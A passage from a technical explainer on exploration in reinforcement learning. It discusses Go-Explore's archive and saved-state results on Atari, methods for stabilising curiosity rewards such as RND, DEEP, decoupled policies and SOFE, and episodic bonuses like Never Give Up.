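After the third round, the algorithm has spent two rounds in the east, much like the curious agent that wanders into the East maze and loses the frontier in the West. But W3 is still in the archive with its saved state. If its chance of selection stayed at 15%, the chance of missing it 20 times in a row would be only about 4%. In the fourth round, the algorithm loads W3 and reaches the end of the corridor. It needs no rewards on the way to W3 and no network that has learned the route.

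The archive is far larger in a real game, so Go-Explore has to divide its exploration among many more cells. In the Atari experiments the archive could hold about 50,000 cells. An exploration run of two billion frames allows at least five million bursts of 100 actions (each action lasts four frames), or about a hundred bursts per cell. A frontier that needs a rare sequence of actions stays in the archive, but the run may end before Go-Explore has tried enough bursts from it.

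### From a route to a policy

The exploration phase produces a list of actions, which works only if the game responds the same way each time. Atari games do this by default, but the standard tests add sticky actions, which randomly repeat the previous action. A single repeated jump can make the rest of the list fail.

Go-Explore therefore has a second phase, which Ecoffet and colleagues call robustification. It trains a neural network with a version of the backward algorithm, which Tim Salimans and Richard Chen published in 2018. The agent starts near the end of the recorded route, close to the final reward, and learns with PPO in a game that now has sticky actions. Each time it matches the recording's score often enough, its starting point moves back a little, until it plays from the beginning. At every stage it has only a short new stretch to learn before it reaches a part it can already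 play.

The agent only has to match the recording's score, not its actions, so it can find better ways to play. In the 2019 version, only 40% of attempts with a single recording succeeded on routes through the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. With ten recordings from separate exploration runs, all five attempts succeeded. The 2021 version also used ten recordings and added ordinary practice from the start of the game.

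The robustification phase also relies on saved simulator states, because it starts the agent partway along a route. It uses more computing than one exploration run. A typical Atari result in 2021 took 30 billion frames, made up of ten exploration runs of two billion frames each and ten billion frames of robustification.

### The scores

All the final scores below are averages for trained policies in games with sticky actions and a random number of idle steps at the start. In 2021, the policies without domain knowledge came from five separate robustification runs. The versions with domain knowledge came from ten, and each run's best policy played 1,000 test games.

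| Version | Cells | How it returns | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | – | – | 11,618 | 0 |
| Average human | – | – | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Go-Explore, 2019 | fixed small images | saved state | 43,763 | no reward found |
| Go-Explore, 2019 | domain knowledge | saved state | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| Go-Explore, 2021 | adjustable small images | saved state | 43,791 | 6,954 |
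| Go-Explore, 2021 | domain knowledge | saved state | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore, 2021 | domain knowledge | learned policy | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The score of 1,731,645 exceeds the human world record of about 1.2 million. The limit of 400,000 frames per game kept it from going higher. Without the limit, one agent often passed 40 million. On Pitfall! the maximum is 112,000.

The version without domain knowledge also ran on nine other games that were hard to explore or where the best earlier agents had scored below the average human. Ecoffet and colleagues report that it beat the average human on all eleven games and the earlier best on ten, and tied the earlier best at the maximum score on Freeway. The exploration phase found routes that scored above the average human on all 55 games they tried. However, these routes are recordings from a predictable game, and the team trained policies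 only for the eleven because of the computation required.

The earlier results in this comparison are the best of 23 algorithms and variants that other researchers had tested with sticky actions. Requiring sticky actions is a sensible rule for testing, but it doesn't equalize training. Most of those algorithms also faced randomness during training, and the older ones often used fewer frames. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that many of the older algorithms had stopped improving.

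Exploration produced only part of the gain on Montezuma's Revenge. In 2021, the exploration phase averaged 24,758 points per run, and the policies trained on its recordings reached 43,791. Some of the increase came from learning from the best of ten recordings, and some from PPO optimizing the score more finely. On three games the trained policies scored lower than the recordings: 7,588 against 13,385 on Gravitar, 2,281 against 3,074 on Venture, and 19,671 against 20,306 on Solaris.

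In every run of the robot task, the exploration phase found a way to put the object on the target shelf within 20 million frames. Robustification then succeeded in 198 of 200 runs. A run counted as successful if the policy's success rate stayed above 98.5% for 150 rounds of training. PPO with a curiosity reward and the same cells never found the task reward.

### Does loading a saved state count?

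After Uber AI Labs announced Go-Explore in 2018, researchers argued about whether an agent should be allowed to jump back to a saved state. Ordinary players of Montezuma's Revenge cannot do this, and neither could most of the agents that Go-Explore beat.

In their 2019 preprint, Ecoffet and colleagues answer by distinguishing two kinds of problem. In the first, only the finished policy has to handle randomness, and training can use any simulator that helps. They put most robotics in this category because learning on a real robot is slow and can damage it. In the second, no good simulator exists, so the agent has to handle randomness while it learns. They suggest separate benchmarks for the two and limit their own claims to the first. This is a fair reply for the robot task, but a score from a method that uses saved states is little evidence of how a curious agent would explore without them.

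Saved states also hide a large travel cost. The 2019 preprint estimates how many frames the same runs would have needed if the agent had replayed each route from the start of the game:

| Run | Frames with saved states | Frames with replay |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, first level, small images | 640 million | 33 billion |
| Montezuma's Revenge, first level, domain knowledge | 58 million | 1.5 billion |
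| Pitfall!, whole experiment, domain knowledge | 4 billion | 1,060 billion |

The replay figures are 26 to 265 times higher, and even replay would work only in a game without randomness. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that the saving is real because almost any modern simulator can store and reload its state. The replay column is more relevant for a robot learning in a real kitchen, though its figures are still optimistic.

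Saved states can also mislead the search, which Ecoffet and colleagues call the busy-highway problem. Suppose a robot can cross a five-lane road directly or take a longer route over a bridge, and a random dash across any one lane succeeds one time in ten. With saved states, the robot can restart from the last lane it crossed, so it needs about 50 attempts in total. The direct route then replaces the bridge route in the archive because it is shorter. But a policy that must cross all five lanes in one go would succeed once in 100,000 tries, and robustification could not make it reliable. Ecoffet and colleagues say that this did not cause serious trouble in their experiments. A mild form of the problem could explain the lower scores on Gravitar, Venture and Solaris, though those recordings could equally have been hard to learn from.

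Saved states are not enough by themselves, however. UCT, a standard planning algorithm that tries out moves inside the game's own simulator, scores zero on Montezuma's Revenge. Fractal Monte Carlo, another planner, restarts groups of random walkers from the more promising ones and reaches 5,600. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that both planners begin again after each move and keep no lasting record of where they have been, so they can circle among the same few places. This is some of the best evidence for the archive, because the planners had the same ability to jump back and got much less out of it. (They also differ from Go-Explore in other ways, such as how they group states and choose moves.)

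### Returning without saved states

In the policy-based version of Go-Explore, the agent has to reach a cell by playing the game instead of jumping to it. Sticky actions stay on throughout training.

A single network learns to reach whichever goal it receives as input. It did badly in early tests when the goal was far away, so the algorithm takes the best recorded route to the chosen cell and gives the network the next cell on that route as its goal. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching that cell and 3 for reaching the last one. Reaching any of the next ten cells on the route also counts, so the agent can skip ahead.

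The agent still earns a reward of 1 for reaching the next cell on its hundredth trip, so a familiar path never becomes as unrewarding as the used-up path in the two-maze example. The reward for a given state and goal also stays the same throughout training.

The policy still samples its actions, so some randomness remains on the way, and the designers had to decide how much. They kept it low and let it rise only when the agent makes no progress. The network's preferences among actions are numbers that a standard formula turns into probabilities. If the agent is more than a set number of steps late for its next goal, the algorithm divides these numbers by

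1 + (0.01 × extra steps)²

Suppose the policy picks one of four actions 99% of the time and the other three equally often. After 100 extra steps, the divisor is 2 and the policy picks its favourite action 85% of the time. After 200 steps, the divisor is 5 and the figure is 51%. When the agent reaches its goal, the divisor returns to 1. This is close to how a remedy for derailment should behave.

After arriving, the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to explore by taking random actions, as before, or by aiming its policy at new goals, such as a neighbouring cell it has never entered. The two methods worked equally well at the start of training. Over the whole run, aiming the policy found about four times as many new cells as random actions did, because a policy that has learned to jump over one pit does not have to rediscover jumping at the next. The agent also found about twice as many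 cells on the way to its goals as through random actions after arriving, so straying a little along the way was useful.

The policy-based version averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames and 20,093 on Pitfall! after 10 billion, and both scores were still rising. The version with saved states and the same kind of cells scored about 18 times higher on Montezuma's Revenge and five times higher on Pitfall!. Different rules account for some of the gap. On Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the policy-based agent's game ended the first time it lost a life, because a bug in the game software blocks progress on the last life.

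Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that Go-Explore's success comes from its overall design and not just from saved states. The result supports that for these two games. The policy-based version also removes the separate imitation phase, although the agent still replayed its best routes and learned from them during training. This version used domain knowledge too, since it ran only with hand-made cells.

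A second team independently developed a similar method, Diverse Trajectory-conditioned Self-Imitation Learning (DTSIL), which came out in 2019 while the Uber group was working on its own policy-based version. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, DTSIL also keeps an archive of cells, follows recorded routes with a learned policy and then explores with random actions. It gives the network a longer stretch of the route, whereas Go-Explore gives only the next cell. It also shifts during training from exploring to repeating its highest-scoring routes.

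After 3.2 billion frames, policy-based Go-Explore outscored DTSIL by about 18,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,000 on Pitfall!, although DTSIL trained and played without sticky actions. Ecoffet and colleagues think that exploring with the policy and raising the randomness only when the agent is stuck explain much of the difference. They did not test either change separately, and the two algorithms also differed in several settings. DTSIL does show that the basic method does not depend on one team's code.

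### Were detachment and derailment the main obstacle?

Ecoffet and colleagues hypothesized that these two failures are the main obstacle to effective exploration. Go-Explore's scores are good evidence that an algorithm designed to avoid both can explore much further than earlier ones. They are weaker evidence about what held the earlier algorithms back, because Go-Explore also changed how states are grouped, how the agent learns from success and how much computing it gets.

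The choice of cells greatly affected the results. In the 2021 experiments, domain knowledge multiplied the score on Montezuma's Revenge by 40 and on Pitfall! by 15. In 2019, the small images that had worked on Montezuma's Revenge found only about 22 of the 255 rooms of Pitfall! and no reward. Many rooms in Pitfall! look almost the same, so the algorithm put different places into the same cell. A promising state that falls into an existing cell does not get its own entry, so Go-Explore can lose it just as a curious agent can. When the team allowed 16 brightness levels instead of eight, the algorithm reached up to 30 rooms before it ran out of memory.

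Good cells don't fully explain Go-Explore's scores. Ecoffet and colleagues cite an agent with a count bonus that used the same domain-knowledge cells and scored 12,240 on Montezuma's Revenge. Policy-based Go-Explore scored eight times as much, and neither agent used saved states. Among tests in large games, this comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of keeping an archive and returning to its cells, though the two agents also differed in their learning algorithms, rewards and training time.

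An agent can remember states and return to them and still score poorly. *Explicit Recall for Efficient Exploration*, a 2019 paper by Honghua Dong and colleagues, described an agent that remembers novel states and returns to them with a learned policy. The agent scored only around 1,000 on Montezuma's Revenge. Ecoffet and colleagues suspect that its list of states was too small, and that it counted a goal as reached only when the pixels nearly matched, which required every moving enemy to be in almost the right position. If they are right, the result again depended on how states were grouped.

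An agent can also do well without an archive of places to return to. Agent57, a curiosity-driven agent, passed the average human score on all the Atari games at about the same time, although it used 100 billion frames and no sticky actions. It scored higher than Go-Explore on four of the eleven games, including Pitfall!, where the comparison is with the version of Go-Explore without domain knowledge.

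### Switching off exploration after the return

A direct test would change one part of the algorithm and keep the rest the same. In *First Go, then Post-Explore*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022) did this for post-exploration, the last step, in which the agent explores after a successful return. They note that the Go-Explore papers compared the whole method with other algorithms but never tested it with and without this step.

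The agent picks a goal from the states it has already seen, tries to reach it with a learned policy, and receives a reward only on arrival. In one version the episode then ends. In the other, the agent continues with random actions for a while, and those steps count toward its training budget. Both versions also learn from failed attempts through hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the agent reached by accident as if it had been the goal. The test measured how well the agent could reach any state in the environment without random exploration.

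The experiments covered five small tasks. Three were grid worlds, one with four rooms and two with lava to avoid, where the agent stored its values in a table. The other two used neural networks to control a simulated robot arm reaching for a point and a ball moving through a U-shaped maze. Agents that kept exploring after reaching a goal, called post-exploration, did better on all five. After 200,000 steps in the four-room world, the agent without post-exploration had stayed mostly around its starting room and had barely entered the last one. The agent with it had covered three rooms thoroughly and was entering the fourth. On the arm and ball tasks, the gap appeared only in the middle of training, because early on the agent seldom reached a goal to explore from, and by the end both versions had seen everything.

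This supports half of the argument about derailment, that an agent gains from exploring more once it has arrived. The experiment did not test the other half, that noise on the way back does harm, because both versions also explored on the way to their goals. In the four-room world, the results are an average over three noise levels, one of which was zero. At zero noise, the agent without post-exploration had almost no source of new behaviour, so the average overstates the benefit for an ordinary agent with some noise.

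The experiment provides little evidence about selection weights. Yang and colleagues describe a rule that picks rarely visited goals more often, but the settings they list turn it off in four of the five tasks and almost off in the fifth, where a goal with 10,000 visits still had 91% of the weight of a goal with one. Post-exploration therefore helped even when the agent chose its goals more or less evenly. All five tasks are far smaller than Montezuma's Revenge, and the paper leaves more complex bodies, such as a simulated ant or humanoid, to future work. Random actions would hardly ever make a humanoid stand up, so an agent with a more complex body would need a better way to explore after reaching its goal.

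Two similar tests on policy-based Go-Explore would provide more evidence about the original hypothesis. To measure detachment, an experimenter could delete every archive entry that the agent has not visited for some time and leave everything else unchanged. To measure derailment, they could keep the whole archive and add as much randomness to the agent's actions on the way to a cell as after it arrives. The size of the drop in performance would show how much each failure matters.

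### Archives for language models

Hand-made cells and visit counts are hard to design for an agent that works with text, because two web pages or conversations rarely match and a designer cannot easily list what matters about them. In 2024, Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune, who was also on the original team, published *Intelligent Go-Explore*. It keeps the archive but replaces the hand-made rules with a large pretrained model. The model chooses which saved state to return to, what to try there, and whether a new state is interesting enough to save.

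This removes the need to define cells in advance, but the search now depends on which states the model rates as interesting. If it gives an important state a low rating, the algorithm may never save that state, much as the small images hid the rooms of Pitfall!. A text game or a program running in an isolated copy of a computer can usually be restored to a saved state, so returning is easy. An agent that has sent an email or changed a live website cannot undo it by loading a copy, so it would need something closer to the policy-based version.

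## Can the policy be given a steadier target?

Go-Explore avoids much of the trouble with a fading reward because its policy learns from recorded routes or from goals that give the same reward on every visit. An agent that keeps its curiosity reward still has to learn from a bonus that shrinks as it learns. Several remedies leave the bonus as it is and change how the policy learns from it.

### Keeping the reward on one scale

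Prediction errors differ greatly in size between games and between stages of training, so a weight η that suits one game can be far too large in another. Burda and colleagues therefore divide RND's reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the curiosity returns, the discounted sums of curiosity reward. If every error shrinks tenfold, the estimate gradually shrinks too, and the policy's rewards return to about their old size.

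Normalisation steadies the overall size of the reward, but it does not stop the reward from moving between places. It also slows the fade. Suppose the typical bonus falls as 1/√t, where t is the number of updates, and the running estimate gives equal weight to all past training. After a million updates, the raw bonus is a thousandth of its starting size, but the normalised bonus has fallen only to about a quarter. This makes it harder for the bonus to disappear by the end of training.

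RND also rescales the observations that its two networks receive by subtracting a running mean, dividing by a running standard deviation and clipping the result to between −5 and 5. A frozen random network cannot adapt to the scale of its inputs, so without this step its outputs may hardly differ from one screen to the next. But the running mean and standard deviation keep changing, so the frozen network's output for a given screen drifts slightly.

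A designer can also give the policy more experience before the reward disappears. When Burda and colleagues ran more copies of the game in parallel, they trained the policy on all of the data but kept the predictor's batches the same size as with 32 copies. With 1,024 copies, the predictor learned from about 3% of the steps, while the policy had 32 times as much data about each passing reward. Agents with a recurrent memory averaged 10,070 points on Montezuma's Revenge with 1,024 copies and 7,570 with 32. But the larger runs took about 16 billion frames, ten times as many as the smaller ones.

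### Separate values for curiosity and for the task

The total return is a sum, so an agent can estimate its parts separately. RND's value network has two outputs, called heads. V_E predicts the future task reward, V_I predicts the future curiosity reward, and the agent adds them to get V = V_E + V_I. Each head can then have its own discount factor and its own rule for what happens when an episode ends.

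Burda and colleagues argue that an agent should count the curiosity reward it can earn after a game over. Suppose it can expect 10 more units by playing safe, while a dangerous jump has a one in five chance of reaching a secret room worth 30 and otherwise ends the game. If future reward stops at game over, the jump is worth 0.2 × 30 = 6 and the agent avoids it. If the agent also counts what it can discover after restarting, say 8 units, the jump is worth 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 12.4 and the agent takes it.

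The task value, by contrast, needs to be cut off at game over, because otherwise the agent may gain by ending the game on purpose. Suppose a reward of 1 lies 50 steps from the start. With γ = 0.99, collecting it once is worth about 0.6. If the task value carried over between episodes, the agent could collect the reward, end the game and repeat, which would be worth about 1.5.

In the experiments, agents whose curiosity value continued past game over found more rooms of Montezuma's Revenge but scored about the same on average. The discount factors had a larger effect on the score, which improved greatly when the task discount was raised from 0.99 to 0.999 and the curiosity discount stayed at 0.99. At a task discount of 0.99, this game's distant rewards count for almost nothing. Raising the curiosity discount to 0.999 as well lowered the score.

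One plausible reason is that a fading reward causes errors in value estimates, and these errors grow with the discount factor. The task reward does not fade, so a long horizon does not add these errors to its value estimates. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no task reward found more rooms with a curiosity discount of 0.999 than with 0.99. The comparison of discounts is also shaky, because it used five runs per setting, and the results were very different when Burda and colleagues repeated the best setting with ten new runs. They suspect that the outcome of a whole run can depend on a choice such as going left or right from the first room, and that changes to their code may have contributed.

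Burda and colleagues had also expected that using two heads would help even without different discounts or episode boundaries, because the task reward is stationary and the curiosity reward is not. They tested this by ending both reward streams at game over, so that only the number of heads differed. A single head did slightly better. Separate heads are therefore useful mainly because they allow different discounts and episode boundaries. The policy still trains on the combined signal, which shifts as the curiosity reward changes.

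Morere and Ramos combine the two values later, when the agent chooses an action. Their agent learns Q from the task reward and a second function, U, from the curiosity reward, and then takes the action with the highest

Q(s,a) + κ U(s,a)

The factor κ weights the curiosity bonus, so setting it to zero removes the bonus from the next decision. An agent that has added the bonus to its task reward would first have to unlearn the bonus.

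The test used Taxi, a small grid where the agent picks up a passenger and drops them off elsewhere. Exploration stopped once the agent had passed five test episodes in a row. Agents with separate functions and agents with an added bonus each reached that point in nine runs out of ten. It took about 111 episodes with separate functions and about 242 with an added bonus. Afterwards, the agents with separate functions averaged a return of 0.08 and those with an added bonus averaged −33, so the leftover bonus had badly damaged their policy.

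In a similar test on a grid with a cliff, Morere and Ramos also stopped the agents from learning when exploration ended. This put the agent with an added bonus at a disadvantage, because it could otherwise have unlearned the remaining effects of the bonus. The bonus in these grids was 0 the first time an agent tried an action in a state and −1 every time after that. It changes only once for each state and action, so the tests show the harm of mixing two rewards better than the harm of a slow fade.

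EMU-Q, a method for larger problems, uses the agent's uncertainty about Q as the bonus and recomputes it after every episode, which keeps the targets for U up to date. On seven control tasks with a reward only at the goal, it found the goal within 100 episodes in every run on five tasks, and in 90% and 60% of runs on the other two. VIME, which adds an information-gain bonus to the task reward, succeeded in 40% to 95% of runs depending on the task, but in its successful runs it was faster on several of the harder tasks. The two methods also differ in their bonus and learning algorithm, so the gap in success rates can't be attributed to the separate functions.

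### One policy to explore, another for the task

Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021) split the agent further in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, DEEP, trains a task policy on the task reward alone and an exploration policy on the curiosity reward alone, both from the same replay buffer. To gather data, the agent picks each action with probability proportional to the product of the probabilities the two policies assign to it.

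Suppose the task policy gives three actions probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and the exploration policy gives them 10%, 80% and 10%. The agent then takes them 11%, 87% and 2% of the time, so the exploration policy largely determines which of the two equally good actions it takes. If the task policy instead gives the first action 98% and the others 1% each, the same exploration policy changes the split only to 92%, 7% and 1%. In tests, the agent uses only the task policy, which is trained without curiosity rewards.

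The exploration policy still has a moving target, and the split lets it chase that target more aggressively. Whitney and colleagues use three measures:

- They compute each bonus from the current visit counts when they draw a step from the buffer, so the buffer holds no stale bonuses.
- They train the exploration policy's Q-function with a large learning rate and two updates per step in the environment. Such fast training could destabilise a task policy, but the exploration policy only has to head roughly the right way.
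- They treat untried actions optimistically. With bonuses of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, no action can be worth more than 100, so an action with a count of zero gets that value. As the count rises, the learned estimate takes over.

The policy needs fast updates because one that changes only between episodes tends to go to the most novel state it knows and stay there until the episode ends, even though the state loses its novelty within a few steps. In a 40 × 40 grid with no task reward, an agent with an ordinary exploration bonus covered the grid much faster than random actions did, but more slowly than the same agent with fast updates. This test had no task policy to protect, so it isolates the effect of adapting quickly.

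Whitney and colleagues then used four simulated control tasks, each in its original form and in a harder version with rarer rewards and less helpful starting positions. The base agent was soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that keeps its actions fairly random. Adding an ordinary bonus made SAC much worse on two of the original tasks. It helped on two of the harder versions and hurt on the other two. DEEP matched or beat plain SAC on all eight task versions, with eight runs on each.

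They also tried an agent with two Q-functions and a single policy trained to maximize their sum. It did worse than the ordinary bonus throughout. Together with Burda and colleagues' result for two heads, this is good evidence that splitting the value estimate is not enough when a single policy network still has to maximize the sum.

DEEP needs an extra network, more updates per step and a novelty measure that the agent can recompute quickly for old data. Whitney and colleagues used a smoothed visit count over a table of at most 32,768 past observations, which is practical when each observation is 6 to 24 numbers, as in these tasks, but harder with images. They also built a corridor with a tiny goal next to the start, where plain SAC found the goal sooner by moving randomly than DEEP did by exploring widely.

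*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar split but trains the exploration policy on the sum of the task and curiosity rewards, like an ordinary curious agent. The task policy never acts during training and learns only from the task rewards in the explorer's data.

If the task policy is an on-policy learner such as A2C, the agent has to correct for the fact that another policy gathered the data. It multiplies each step's effect by

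probability under the task policy / probability under the explorer

If the task policy would take an action 90% of the time and the explorer takes it 10% of the time, the action gets a weight of 9 in the update. If the explorer takes it only 0.1% of the time, the weight is 900, and a single step can dominate the update. Schäfer and colleagues saw such instability in their weights, and some of it coincided with sudden drops in the task policy's score. Clipping the weights did not fix the problem. A penalty that keeps the two policies close together made the scores steadier, but it also gives up part of the separation between them.

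The clearest demonstration of the split is an experiment in which the explorer received no task reward. On DeepSea, a grid task with a single distant reward, the task policy learned to solve the task even though the explorer that supplied its data never scored well. In a harder corridor task, the two policies diverged and the task policy's performance suffered.

Schäfer and colleagues also varied the weight of the bonus from 0.01 to 100. On the smallest DeepSea grid, two of their three decoupled agents came close to the best score at almost every weight, while ordinary agents often failed when the weight was large. In the corridor, every agent failed when the weight was very small or very large.

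A second test varied how fast the count bonus fades by having each visit add an amount k, from 0.01 to 100, to the count. If the count starts at zero, the bonus after N visits is 1/√(kN), which is the ordinary bonus divided by √k. For count bonuses, then, this test largely repeats the one on the weight. It is more informative for prediction-error bonuses, where Schäfer and colleagues changed the predictor's learning rate.

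In the corridor tasks, the agent is rewarded for reaching a goal and for staying there, but a curiosity bonus can lower its score by drawing it away. With the goal 30 cells away and nothing beyond it, A2C averaged 0.28 without a bonus, −0.33 with a count bonus, and 0.55 with a count bonus and separate policies. With 30 more empty cells past the goal, the averages were 0.42, −0.06 and 0.22. Separating the policies undid much of the harm, but in the longer corridor the agent still did better with no bonus. Separation also didn't help with every bonus. With a forward-model bonus in the shorter corridor, the agent averaged 1.16 with a single policy and 0.52 with separate ones.

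### Showing the policy the counts

Creus Castanyer and colleagues object that using separate policies protects only the task policy, while the exploration policy still has to learn from a shifting reward. Their method, Stationary Objectives for Exploration (SOFE), gives the policy the quantities that determine the size of the bonus. For a count bonus, the policy receives the current observation and the whole table of counts.

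Suppose an agent can enter any of three rooms, A, B and C, at each step, and the Nth visit to a room gives a reward of 1/√N. If the agent is in A and the visit counts are 4 for A, 9 for B and 1 for C, the next visit would give 0.45 in A, 0.32 in B and 0.71 in C, so C is best for the next step. In another run, the agent may be in A with counts of 4, 1 and 9, and then B gives 0.71 and C gives 0.32. A policy that receives only the current room as input can't distinguish these situations, but one that also receives the counts can. With the counts included, the reward for entering C with counts of 4, 9 and 1 is always 0.71. The Bellman equation also accounts for the fading reward correctly, because the next state includes C's higher count.

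The price is a much larger set of states. Without the counts there are three. With them, the number of possible combinations of room and counts after T visits is 3 × T(T + 1)/2:

| Visits so far | Possible states with counts |
|---|---|
| 10 | 165 |
| 100 | 15,150 |
| 1,000 | about 1.5 million |

With ten rooms, there are about four trillion possible count tables after 100 visits. If the counts run over the whole of training, their total rises at every step, so the agent never meets the same state twice. It can learn only by generalising from similar counts. Creus Castanyer and colleagues hypothesise that neural networks are better at this than at following a reward that keeps changing. Counts that restart with each episode are easier to learn from, because the early counts recur in every episode.

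In a sparse-reward maze, PPO and A2C came near the best return only when they received the visit counts as input. The researchers also tested SOFE on pure exploration in three mazes and a large 3D map with lava, water and jump pads. Agents generally covered more ground when they saw the counts, although the reward was the same. To check that the agents used the counts, the researchers gave trained PPO agents a false table showing every place but one as visited, and the agents headed for that place. This suggests that the counts worked as a map of where to go, which could explain the better coverage even if a steadier reward played no part.

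The SOFE experiments on images used E3B, a method that gives a large bonus when an observation is unlike the earlier ones in the same episode. A 512 × 512 matrix summarises those earlier observations, and SOFE passes either the matrix or its diagonal to the policy through an additional network. E3B could solve the rooms task in MiniHack, a dungeon game, without SOFE. In the maze game from the Procgen benchmark, which changes its layout and look every episode, E3B reached the goal consistently only with SOFE. The matrix fully determines the bonus for a given observation only if the network that encodes the observations doesn't change.

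SOFE is harder to apply to RND, whose predictor has far too many weights to feed to the policy the way a table of counts can be. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested SOFE only with count bonuses, E3B and a reward for state entropy. A policy trained with SOFE also keeps needing its extra inputs, such as counts, even after exploration no longer matters.

### The DeepSea scores

Creus Castanyer and colleagues write in their abstract that SOFE outperforms earlier methods for stabilising curiosity rewards. They support this by comparing it with Schäfer and colleagues' decoupled agents on DeepSea. The agent starts at the top left of an N × N grid and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. Only the bottom right corner gives a reward, which is 1, and each step to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, so the best possible return is 0.99. A random policy reaches that corner about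 once in a thousand episodes at N = 10 and once in a billion at N = 30.

The table adds the ordinary count-bonus agents from Schäfer and colleagues' paper, which the SOFE comparison leaves out.

| Learner | Use of the count bonus | N = 10 | N = 14 | N = 20 | N = 24 | N = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | added to the task reward | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| A2C | separate policies | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
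| A2C | SOFE | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| PPO | added to the task reward | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| PPO | separate policies | 0.61 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.63 | −0.01 |
| PPO | SOFE | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| DQN | separate policies | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| DQN | SOFE | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

The claim in the abstract holds for DQN on the three largest grids. At N = 30, SOFE averages 0.42 against 0.10 for separate policies, although the result is unsteady, with a standard deviation of 0.33. With A2C, SOFE is behind separate policies on four of the five grids. With PPO, it is ahead on three and behind on two, including N = 24, where it scores 0.07 against 0.63.

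The results for the ordinary bonus agents count against both remedies. Plain PPO with a count bonus scores higher than PPO with SOFE on every grid, and plain A2C beats both other versions of A2C at N = 14, 20 and 24. Plain A2C's score at N = 20 is the highest in the table.

These comparisons across papers are rough. The figures for the decoupled agents are almost identical in the two papers, so Creus Castanyer and colleagues probably reused them instead of rerunning the agents. Their own agents used different code and settings. Schäfer and colleagues average the score over 100 tests spread through training, so it depends on how fast an agent learns as well as how good its final policy is. An agent that solved the task halfway through training would score about 0.5.

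The table also lacks the most important comparison for SOFE, a DQN agent with an ordinary count bonus and no counts in its input. Without it, we can't tell how much of DQN's lead comes from SOFE. DQN might still benefit most from SOFE, because its replay buffer normally fills up with outdated bonuses. Under SOFE, each stored step includes the counts from the time of the visit, so its old bonus remains correct for that input. A2C and PPO discard old data, so they have less to gain.

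### Averaging over past policies

Some agents explore by trying to visit all states equally often, which is the same as maximizing the entropy of the states they visit. The usual reward for this is −log p(s), where p(s) is the estimated share of time the agent spends in state s. It has the same problem as other curiosity rewards, because the reward for a state falls as the policy visits it more often.

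Suppose a corridor runs ten cells in each direction from the start, and p measures where the latest policy ends up. A policy that always goes left makes the left end common, so the next policy goes right. The right end then becomes common, so the policy after that goes left again. Each policy visits only one end, and training never settles.

If p is instead averaged over all past policies, the swings shrink, because the hundredth policy can change the average by only about one percentage point. With 51% of past visits at the left end and 49% at the right, the rewards are 0.67 and 0.71, so a new policy gains little by favoring the right end. Together, the policies visit both ends about equally, although no single policy does.

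To use such a set, the agent draws one policy at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Averaging the policies' action probabilities would not work, because the average of "always left" and "always right" is a coin toss at every step, and ten tosses all come out the same only once in 512 attempts. The agent therefore has to store the old policies, as PC-PG does with its policy cover, or train another network to reproduce their combined behaviour. The set also gives the agent many ways to explore but no single policy for a task.

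SOFE handles the same reward with less computation. Creus Castanyer and colleagues model the states the agent has visited in the current episode with a bell curve, which has only a mean and a variance. The reward −log p(s) is then the squared distance from the mean divided by twice the variance, plus a term that depends only on the variance. If the mean position is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a visit to position 16 earns a reward 4.5 higher than a visit to position 10, and this difference changes as the mean and variance change. When the policy receives the mean and variance as input, the reward becomes a fixed function of that input. In a maze test with six runs, agents with this input covered more of the maze per episode than agents without it. But a single bell curve describes a maze poorly, because it puts the highest probability at the average of the visited positions even if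 that point lies inside a wall.

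## Can the reward be renewed once it has faded?

The remedies for a moving target let the curiosity reward run out and change only how the agent learns from it. A designer can instead change the reward so that familiar places become rewarding again. This could help an agent that has lost track of a frontier, because it would earn rewards on the way back. But a reward that keeps returning also keeps biasing the policy away from the task. That bias would otherwise fade with the reward, so the designer needs another way to remove it.

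### A bonus that grows back

The bonus in Dyna-Q+ grows with the time since the agent last visited a place. A simple formula with this property is

bonus = κ√τ

where τ is the number of steps since the agent was last there and κ sets the size. With κ = 0.01, the bonus is 0.1 after 100 steps and 1 after 10,000.

Regrowth solves part of the two-maze problem, because the agent can relearn a forgotten route cell by cell once the cells along it give a reward again.

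Ecoffet and colleagues object that the cycle could then repeat endlessly, and the formula partly supports them, because the bonus grows back just as fast in an exhausted dead end as on the way to a frontier. An agent that tours 10,000 familiar cells returns to each one after 10,000 steps, so it collects a bonus of 1 at every step. In the earlier treasure example, a bonus of more than 0.01 per step was enough to keep the agent from taking a treasure worth 1. To stay below that limit, κ would have to be under 0.0001, and a cell would then have to go unvisited for 100 million steps to regain a bonus of 1.

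### Starting again in every episode

An episodic bonus resets each time a new episode starts. The simplest version is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits in the current episode only. The first step into a room earns 1 even if the agent has entered that room in a million earlier episodes. The bonus then falls quickly within the episode, so the agent has a reason to keep moving.

Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, built an Atari agent around this idea. Exact counts are useless when screens rarely recur, so the agent stores a feature vector for every screen of the current episode. The features come from a network that learns to work out which action led from one screen to the next, as in Pathak and colleagues' method. For each new screen, the agent finds the k most similar vectors in its memory and computes

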